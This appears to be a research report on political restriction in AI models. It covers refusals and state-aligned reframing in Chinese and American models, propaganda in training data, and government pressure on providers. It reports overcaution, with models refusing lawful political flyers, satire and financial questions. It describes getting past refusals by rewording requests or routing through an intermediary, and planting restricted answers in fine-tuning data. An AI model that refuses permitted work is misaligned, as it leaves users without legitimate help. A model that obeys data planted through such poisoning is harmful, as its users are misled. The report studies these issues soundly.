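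Newer models may also be shifting from refusing to answer to reframing the subject. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 1989 protests, and also asked about some of these subjects without images. Two AI judges checked 21,708 replies for refusals and, separately, for "state-aligned framing", meaning that the reply promotes the official account over the documented record. Examples include calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre, or a column of tanks in Beijing a military parade.

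The main judge found reframing in 12.9% of the Chinese models' replies and 4.0% of the others'. The gap was wider on sensitive images (18.4% against 5.9%) than on harmless ones (3.5% against 0.4%). The second judge and the human experts also found more reframing in the Chinese models, but only about 1.6 times as much as in the others. With just two non-Chinese models, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The language of the question had a more consistent effect. Reframing was nearly three times as common in Chinese as in English, and all nine models reframed more often in Chinese.

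The models reframed most often when the question contained no image. When asked in text alone to introduce a person or event, they reframed 36.5% of the time and refused 25.0% of the time. When shown a picture of the same subject, they reframed 9.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may not recognise the person or event in a picture, and then has nothing to reframe.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen image models, reframing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6%. Four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically, because even a steady rise or fall would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 possible orders, or 8.3% of the time (p = 0.083), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different design.

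Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of how far a model restricts political information. In the image study, an automatic search for refusal phrases found 73% of open refusals but less than 5% of reframed answers. If a model's refusal rate falls from one version to the next, the model may have become more open, or it may have started giving the official account instead of refusing.

The alternatives to counting refusals have problems too. Checking for missing facts flags too many innocent omissions. In the image study, 83% of the Chinese models' replies and 89% of the others' failed a check for accuracy and expected facts, mostly because of such omissions. Judging whether an answer favours a government's account is subjective. The three human experts agreed much less about this than about refusals, and both AI judges missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified.

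Users can also sometimes get help after a model refuses. In preliminary tests by Liu and colleagues, reworded requests often succeeded, and the models that refused most often were not the hardest to bypass.

The choice of measure may also explain why studies disagree about whether Chinese models restrict more in Chinese or in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, and Yang and colleagues found more reframing in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found a larger gap between China and other countries in English. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English. The author suspects that developers deliberately promote Beijing's position to English speakers. Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion, and two other Chinese models, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5, differed by only one question between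 the languages.

### Whether restrictions stay with a downloaded model

Naseh and colleagues report that R1 still gives stock replies when people run it on their own machines, so the replies come from its weights and not from DeepSeek's filters. The researchers also put the same questions to DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's cloud, and it gave restricted answers to 13% of them, a lower share than R1.

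DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues asked these models all of their roughly 10,000 questions, and only 0.15% to 0.30% of the replies showed restriction. That result contradicts *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, which cites their study for the claim that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it.

One model's restrictions can carry over to another if the training examples contain them. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then gave restricted replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers could therefore import the restrictions by accident and not detect them with the usual tests.

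Other restrictions are built into the service that runs a model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle material for influence campaigns, includes 200 prompts with claims critical of China that also appear in mainstream Western reporting. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, blocked 55 of them with a content filter, so the model never answered. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower for these prompts than for harmless political ones. The drop was less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested.

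A service filter can depend on the route a request takes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 financial questions as "high risk" when they came through Moonshot's own interface. It answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot through an intermediary. Researchers who test only one route can therefore attribute a service filter's refusals to the model, or miss the filter altogether.

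Refusals were rare in that study (18 in 23,736 attempts), but some concerned ordinary business. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

A Chinese open-weight model can still repeat the government's positions after someone modifies it to stop refusing, although many users assume that this modification removes political censorship. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a copy modified in this way. The copy no longer refused any question about the events of 1989, and its answers moved somewhat away from the Chinese government's position. But it still used the official Chinese names for those events as if they were neutral, and in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, it affirmed that Taiwan is part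 of the People's Republic.

Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't remove its political position. A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect than the modification and almost completely reversed the copy's position on Taiwan. These results come from one Chinese model and its copy. Ko also has a political stake in the question as a member of Taiwan's parliament.

### Why the tests don't prove that regulation is the cause

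These tests can't confirm that regulation causes the behaviour they found, though it is an obvious explanation because Chinese law requires much of that behaviour. Researchers can't assign models to countries at random, and Chinese and American models differ not only in regulation but also in training text, design, customers and their developers' safety policies. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the place names in requests to the same model. Their method shows whether a place name changes the model's response, but not how the model came to respond that way.

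Several causes could produce the same pattern. Developers may train their models to refuse broadly to avoid penalties. Training the models to refuse dangerous requests may have led them to refuse anything that sounds sensitive. The models may also have learned official positions from their training text, which includes state media. American models show similar but weaker tendencies, which suggests that some of this behaviour can arise even when the developer doesn't answer to Chinese regulators.

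Comparing models from before and after the rules would give stronger evidence, but there is very little data for this. One of the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, a version of ChatGLM, predates the Interim Measures of August 2023, and it refused far less than the other three. But ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its lower refusal rate just as well. The series of Qwen models that Yang and colleagues tested begins in August 2024, a year after the Measures took effect, so it doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison.

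Better evidence could come from a company that trained separate versions of a model for users in China and abroad, or from internal records of the answers a company changed to pass the launch test. For now, the most direct evidence is the regulator's account of its 2025 campaign.

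## Do models built elsewhere repeat the restrictions of repressive states?

China's rules don't bind American companies when they serve users in other countries. Yet the American models that Liu and colleagues tested were more reluctant to help with Chinese politics than with other countries' politics. Two studies published in 2026 help show whether other repressive states benefit from the same reluctance, and how it might arise. The Oversight Board counted the writing requests about ten governments that ten models refused. A team of social scientists traced government-scripted news from Chinese newspapers into models' training text.

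### Asking for criticism of ten governments

The Oversight Board chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. In March 2026 it sent seven requests about each target, five times each, to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Of the 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

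Two of the requests were for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three were for yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The other two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The Board wrote all the requests in English and sent them from an internet address in Australia. It identified refusals with automatic classifiers, which agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample of 390 responses.

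The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and satirical limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board found that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests) were 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

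These averages hide large differences between models. The Board gives separate rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
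| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" to mean Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often, but at almost the same rate for both groups, so its refusals seem to reflect a general tendency to avoid writing political material. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast complied with every request, so a provider can evidently build a model that criticises the King of Thailand as readily as the King of the United Kingdom.

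The table gives the number of refusals to write flyers about named leaders, which show the pattern in more detail. The Board made each request five times.

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
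| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Models' refusals did not always match a country's speech laws, as Turkey and Taiwan show. The Board classed Turkey as restrictive, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan. Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests for flyers and limericks about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of these requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4 (the Board's shorthand for Opus 4.1), the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. Perhaps these models treat anything close to Taiwan's dispute with China as sensitive, but the Board did not test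 this.

The Board's Taiwan figures for other models are inconsistent. Its table shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan, but its text reports that this model refused none. The two agree only if the table's Google and DeepSeek rows were swapped, in which case the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3.

Most of the models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models are more reluctant to help people organise than to help one person write. The Board's comparison isolates this difference less well, because only the flyer request states that a protest is taking place. The two requests also differ in tone and format, and any of these differences could affect how often models refuse.

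### Opinions and violence

A country's speech laws made no clear difference to how often models refused to give an opinion, which was 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions. The developer's general approach to politics seems to matter more here. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost never declined to give an opinion, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash often declined regardless of the country. Gemini 3 Flash would write a flyer attacking any leader but often wouldn't say whether that leader had done a good job.

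The models refused 94% of the violent requests about permissive jurisdictions and 92% of those about restrictive ones. Rates this close to 100% can't differ by much. Grok 4 Fast refused fewer of these requests, and its rates differed more, at 89% for restrictive jurisdictions and 61% for permissive ones.

When models did give opinions, they were less likely to recommend supporting a restrictive government than a permissive one, but more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive one. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never recommended supporting an authority in a restrictive jurisdiction, often citing human rights, but it advised against protesting in all five such jurisdictions.

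Concern for the user's safety could explain this combination. The Board examined the reasoning behind responses that advised against protesting, and found that it mentioned "risk" in 57% of 232 responses for restrictive jurisdictions and 12% of 145 for permissive ones. A few models account for most of these results, however, because a model that declines to give an opinion contributes nothing to the comparison. Llama and Grok produced most of the difference on support, and Llama and the DeepSeek models produced most of the difference on protest.

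### How much the Board's experiment can prove

The main result depends on two request wordings and ten jurisdictions that the Board selected by hand. The restrictive jurisdictions differ from the permissive ones in more than their speech laws. For example, protesting is more dangerous there, and outsiders have written about their rulers in different terms. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the law.

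The Oversight Board warns that models might be less willing to help demonstrators in Brisbane who want to speak out against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but it didn't test that case. Its flyer request begins by saying that there is a protest in the country concerned, so a model asked to criticise the Saudi government had reason to assume that the flyer would be handed out in Saudi Arabia, even though the user's internet address was Australian. A better test would criticise the same government but move the protest to Brisbane. If models still refused, concern for the demonstrators' safety would be a much less plausible reason.

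The limericks avoid part of this problem because they involve no protest. But the headline rates of 14% and 34% combine limericks with flyers, and some of the limericks that counted as refusals may just be weak jokes.

The Board accessed the models through cloud services instead of consumer apps, and used a system prompt to tell every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. ChatGPT and the Gemini app have their own system prompts and filters, so they could refuse more or less often. The results are more informative about products that other companies build on these models, since those companies get access in a similar way.

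Providers have also released newer models since the Board's test. Liu and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in their group of American models, so the reluctance over China probably persists in models newer than those the Board tested. No comparable follow-up exists for Thailand, Cambodia or Saudi Arabia.

The Board gets its money from a trust that Meta funded, and one of the ten models was Meta's. The Board says Meta had no role in the research. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press emailed several AI companies about the study and received no immediate replies.

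### From state media to training text

A government can also influence a model without restricting it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that states which control their media fill the web with favourable text, that developers collect this text for training, and that the models then produce more favourable text about those states. The effect should be strongest in the country's own language, where there is less independent text to balance it. The researchers tested the argument in six studies, five of them about China.

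The researchers first looked for Chinese propaganda in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They call both sets "state-coordinated media". They measured how much the five-word sequences in two documents overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. A score that high usually means that one text copies the other or that both copy a third.

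About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text. There were 12 times as many matches as documents containing text from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The researchers also report a ratio of 41, but that exaggerates the difference because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from Wikipedia's own site.

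Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so the second study tested for signs of memorisation. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave the first ten words of each to five GPT and Claude models, and checked whether the models completed them almost word for word. The models did this for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web text. Their training data therefore probably included this material. However, a model's ability to recite a phrase doesn't show that the phrase changed its answers to other questions.

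To test for such a change, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. They chose it because its original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics, and a third on other Chinese text from CulturaX. All three then went through the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had received only the post-training.

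After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with the 50% expected if the articles had made no difference. These percentages measure how often the answer became more favourable, not by how much. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so than the scripted news. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country.

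This is the paper's best causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the training text. But they trained the model on the propaganda last, and later training tends to affect a model more than earlier training. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among a vast amount of other text, so the effect could be much smaller.

The next two studies therefore asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. According to Tang, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on how one defines "democracy". Researchers translated pairs of GPT-3.5's answers into the same language, and nine research assistants compared them without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions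 that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

When an AI model was the judge, the preference was stronger for the larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that real people typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Even without propaganda, Chinese text could be more favourable to China, because people often write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. Waight and colleagues address this objection in their last study, which covers 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. National pride alone should make models more favourable to a country in its own language everywhere, while media control should do so mainly where the press is less free.

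The results match the second prediction. In countries with low scores on the World Press Freedom Index, answers in the local language were more favourable to the authorities than answers in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the local-language answers were more critical. The pattern remained when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways that affect what their citizens write. For instance, fear of arrest could keep criticism off the web even if the state published nothing.

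### Whether newer models do the same

The paper took about a year and a half to get through peer review. By then the companies had "essentially retired" the models it covered, according to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority. They repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the study of 37 countries on newer models, and report that the findings hold.

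*Cross-National Audit*, the new comparison of countries, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Less press freedom again goes with more favourable answers in the local language. Unlike the earlier comparison, this one leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so the comparison omits a large share of DeepSeek's behaviour. The figures describe the tone of the answers that models gave and can't be added to the Board's refusal rates.

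Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist at Esade Business School who took part in neither study, told Tang that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent sources. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment on the *Nature* paper.

### Four possible causes

Propaganda in the training text may explain the differences between languages well, but it doesn't explain the refusals the Oversight Board found nearly as well. The Board asked its questions in English, which has plenty of critical reporting on Xi Jinping and Mohammed bin Salman. A model that had absorbed these governments' praise of themselves should also recommend supporting them, but the models did so less often than for permissive governments. Ordinary text could still contribute, because news reports about people jailed for insulting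 the Thai king may teach a model to associate the subject with danger. The Board thinks such associations might explain some of the weaker differences, and that post-training is more likely to explain the consistent ones.

Caution about protest and personal danger would explain more of the Board's results, including why models refused flyers more often than limericks and why they warned users about risk while criticising the governments concerned. Claude Sonnet 4 cited danger to people when it refused flyers about Xi and King Vajiralongkorn. But models' stated reasons are unreliable, and danger can't explain why Claude refused four of the five flyers against the president of Taiwan, where criticising him is legal.

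Fear of liability under foreign speech laws could lead companies to restrict their models. All six providers tell users not to violate local laws, and some refusals refer to such laws. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting royalty in almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. But a model can learn about those laws from its training text, without any involvement from Google's lawyers. Google's other model, Gemini 3 Flash, refused none of the requests for flyers and satirical limericks, although Google faces the same legal risk with both models. A company worried about Thai law could also restrict answers only for users in Thailand, as social media companies do when they block a post in a single country.

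Undisclosed government requests are the explanation with the least evidence. The Board names direct or indirect government influence as a likely factor, but it studied only the models' responses and documents no request from any government. Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models' output, though they expect future attempts. The difference between Google's two models counts against a request covering all of the company's products, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of such requests unless companies disclose them, which the Board wants them to do.

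Whether the refusals count as censorship depends partly on which of these causes produced them. The legal commentator Clay Calvert uses that word for the Oversight Board's findings, which he calls a real problem on an international scale (Calvert (2026), *Chilling Political Dissent*). The Board's own report, *An Export We Don’t Want*, is more careful and attributes many of the effects to a possible lack of "due diligence rather than deliberate censorship". Without a state's order or pressure, the refusals are not government-directed censorship, even when they protect the same rulers from the same criticism and leave the user without the flyer.

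## How do other governments press companies to change what models say?

Private requests from officials seldom become public, but many governments also press companies openly. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) draws on two studies of 12 countries and regions by the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The studies found that governments often control models' answers with laws that were not written for AI, such as those on national security or propaganda against the state. The measures range from a ministry's letter to a prison sentence, and officials have often acted after a particular answer caused offence.

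### India's advisory after Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer broke India's 2021 rules for online platforms and parts of its criminal code. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar did not accept unreliability as an excuse for breaking the law.

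On 1 March, weeks before a general election, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory requiring platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI models to Indian users (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). Platforms also had to guard against bias and against algorithms that favour particular positions or ideas.

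IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that advisories are not binding in India. But this one referred to due diligence duties that are binding on platforms under the 2021 rules. A platform that ignored the advisory had to consider that it might lose its legal immunity for content on its service.

Technology companies objected to the advisory, which Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer required permission or a status report from each platform but kept the other obligations, according to the compliance firm Lexplosion. Nachiappan sees the quick reversal as a sign of nimble policymaking. But Google had responded to the minister's complaint before the ministry issued the March advisory, so withdrawing the permission requirement did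 not undo that earlier pressure.

India has since relied on its platform rules. In 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the rule on takedown notices and to Sahyog, the government portal for sending them. The court called the system "an instrument of public good" and held that X, as an American company, could not claim the Indian Constitution's free-speech rights, according to the *Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University Newsletter 27 November 2025* (2025). The case was about social media, but it also matters for AI because Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, publishes many of its answers as posts on X.

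### Turkey's court order against Grok

In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Within days, Grok was posting vulgar insults in Turkish about President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered internet providers to block about 50 posts, though Grok itself stayed available.

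Turkish authorities did not need an AI law because existing laws already restricted speech. Insulting the president is punishable by up to four years in prison, and another law protects Atatürk's memory. Turkey has also had an internet censorship law since 2007. Zhang and Sastry report that the authorities used it to remove or ban more and more websites, especially after the Gezi Park protests of 2013.

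The offence of insulting the president covers serious criticism as well as obscenities, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a conviction for it had violated free expression. The government's supporters can still fairly say that obscenities about a dead parent contribute nothing to political debate.

xAI removed offensive posts and withdrew the instruction. It was also facing outrage over English-language posts in which Grok praised Hitler, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the Turkish order contributed. There is little sign of a lasting effect abroad, since Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and satirical limericks in March 2026, although the Grok account on X may behave differently.

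### Prison sentences for users in Vietnam

In December 2025, Vietnamese courts passed sentences over political material made with AI. Vietnam's first dedicated AI law took effect only at the start of 2026, according to Comparitech's *AI legislation*, so the sentences must have rested on older criminal law. Its penal code punishes propaganda against the state and the "abuse" of democratic freedoms, regardless of the tools used. The government says these offences protect the state and public order. The 2026 law adds risk levels for AI systems and labels for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), but does not repeal those offences.

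A government can prosecute a user without any action from the provider. The model still gives the same answers in Vietnam as everywhere else, so a researcher who tested it would find no new refusals. Prosecution can still suppress speech, because people who fear prison may never ask the model for the flyer.

### Russia's domestic models

Two prominent Russian chat models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. Noels and colleagues asked 14 Chinese, Russian and Western models, including these two, about political figures in six languages. They found some censorship in models from all three groups, but it was mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience.

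Russian speech law gives Sber and Yandex good reason to be careful. Since March 2022, spreading "false information" about the armed forces has carried a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and "discrediting" them is also an offence. The government says these laws protect the army and public safety, while critics point out that people have been imprisoned under them for describing the war in Ukraine accurately. The laws don't set a standard for chatbot answers, so the companies have to judge for themselves which answers are legally risky. The state also controls Sber and could influence its chatbot, GigaChat, without a public order. As with the Chinese models, testing the chatbots' answers can't show how much the law contributed to them.

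### Elections and hate speech in Europe

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. It gave them profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties and asked which party suited each voter best. In more than half of the cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, whatever the profile. The authority called the chatbots "unreliable and clearly biased", as Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt report, and advised people not to use them to decide how to vote. It also urged providers to stop their chatbots from giving such advice, but this public warning did not bind the companies.

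In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) compare the Dutch warning on chatbots to the American government's campaign for "neutral" models. They argue that Europeans readily see how officials could use that campaign to promote their own views, but overlook the same danger when a European authority complains of bias.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the Dutch authority objected to inaccurate advice, not to a political opinion. It found that chatbots sent voters to parties that didn't match their stated views, and anyone can check for that error without deciding which party is right. The critics have a stronger case against the remedy, because a provider that wants to avoid giving voting advice may also block harmless questions, such as what each party proposes on housing.

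Poland's complaint concerned the same version of Grok as the Turkish order. In July 2025, Grok posted abuse about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report the matter to the European Commission, which supervises X under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and reduce "systemic risks". Gawkowski warned that algorithms were driving a new level of hate speech. He argued that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence, but the right at stake under Article 19 is the user's.

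The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok in January 2026, mainly over sexualised images. The insults to Polish politicians have therefore not led to a clear decision on whether European law requires a provider to prevent such posts.

### Why governments use older laws

Existing laws are quicker to use than new AI laws, which can take years to pass and enforce. Police, prosecutors and courts already know how to handle cases of insult or propaganda. These older offences also usually apply whatever technology someone used, and many are vague enough to cover situations their drafters did not foresee.

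New AI laws also tend to have other purposes, such as sorting systems by risk or labelling synthetic media. South Korea has a general AI law modelled on the European Union's. But in the first of the two Future of Free Speech studies, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) blame the strict use of defamation law for limits on online speech there, including AI-generated content.

The study scored six jurisdictions on how well their laws and policies protect speech in generative AI. The United States scored highest, slightly ahead of the European Union (91.3%), followed by Brazil (85.8%), South Korea (70.0%), India (58.5%) and China (12.0%). The scores reflect the viewpoint of an organisation that campaigns for free expression, and they do not measure models' answers. India scored low partly because its existing laws could lead companies to remove lawful speech and officials to enforce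 the rules selectively.

Older laws against offences such as insult and propaganda fit AI poorly because they assume a human speaker who means what they say. When a model produces the words, the authorities have to choose another target. Indian officials turned to the provider, the Turkish court acted against the posts, and Vietnamese courts punished users. This choice matters because a provider under pressure may restrict its model for everyone, whereas a frightened user restricts only themselves.

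### How a local demand can become a worldwide rule

Calvet-Bademunt points out that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so foreign governments may shape the answers that American voters receive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country bans jokes about its king, and that a separate version for that country would cost the provider $2 million a year in training, testing and legal advice. If refusing the jokes everywhere would cost only $100,000 in lost customers, the provider has a good commercial reason to do so, even if every other country allows them.

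How much work a separate version takes depends on where the provider puts the restriction. The provider can vary a filter or system prompt by the user's location, but a refusal trained into the weights applies to everyone who uses them. Limiting that refusal to one country takes a second set of weights, which the provider has to test separately whenever it updates the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit a trained-in refusal to one country.

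Companies may also restrict themselves before a government orders them to. The Eternally Radical Idea's *FIRE weighs in on Oversight Board AI report* (2026), a newsletter from an American free-speech group, warns that authoritarian governments may trust companies to censor themselves in order to keep access to a market. Social media offers a precedent. A Turkish free-expression association argues that platforms in Turkey censor to protect their commercial interests, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University Newsletter 22 January 2026* (2026).

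There is little direct evidence that a demand from one country has changed a model's political answers everywhere. The closest case is Google's Gemini. In March 2024, while the first Indian advisory was in force, Google announced that Gemini would decline many questions about elections in India, and it applied the same policy in other countries with elections that year. But Google had already announced such limits in December 2023, before the dispute over Modi, so the Indian government did not start the policy, though it may have made the company more cautious.

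Providers can also limit a restriction to certain countries. In January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, X stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. In the same week, it blocked the generation of new images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal.

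### Protection from abuse and protection from criticism

Measures against sexual images of children, sexual images made without consent and fraud protect identifiable victims, who would deserve that protection even if no politician were involved. Calvet-Bademunt, a critic of much AI regulation, agrees that governments need to tackle such harms. A measure against political criticism mainly protects officials from the judgement of the people they govern. Fraud and false alarms can also justify acting against a user without any political motive. According to Chesterman's *Why policing truth is no longer enough*, the authorities in Singapore suspended water activities at a reservoir and searched it after receiving an AI-generated photograph of a crocodile there, and a man now faces a charge over the incident.

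India's 2024 advisory combined both kinds of measure. It followed a December 2023 advisory on misinformation spread through deepfakes, and it asked platforms to label synthetic material that could deceive people. Those labels could help a voter recognise a forged speech or a customer recognise a cloned voice. The clause on bias was much broader, and an official could use it against a forged video or against an honest summary of what Modi's critics say about him. When the ministry revised the advisory two weeks later, it kept both the labels and the bias clause, although it could have removed the clause alone.

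## May the United States government dictate what a model says?

American officials have less legal power over speech than officials in India or Turkey. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to abridge the freedom of speech, although private companies may still restrict their own products. A statute that required every chatbot to praise the president would almost certainly fail in court. But officials can also influence models through what the government buys, through complaints to companies, and by punishing a company that rejects their terms. The law on these methods is much less settled. (Export controls, which the government used against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, are a separate power.)

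### Whether a model's answers are speech, and whose

The First Amendment protects a model's answers only if they are someone's speech or someone has a right to receive them. Chatbots have no constitutional rights, so the provider or the user has to claim that protection.

A provider can argue that it speaks through its model as an editor speaks through a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts by their own standards. Post-training involves comparable choices. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful, a human may not have made the expressive choice. The same question applies to chatbots, because nobody at the company reads an answer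 before the user does. The provider's claim therefore looks stronger for a deliberate policy, such as declining to joke about politicians, than for an answer nobody planned.

Users can also claim free-speech protection, because someone who uses a model to make a satire is its author, as with any other tool. In 2024, the maker of an AI-generated parody of Kamala Harris challenged a California law against deceptive election content. A federal judge in the state blocked the law that year and struck it down in 2025.

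In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The law violated the First Amendment rights of the Americans receiving the mail, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had such rights. The same reasoning could protect people who read a chatbot's answers, even if those answers have no human author.

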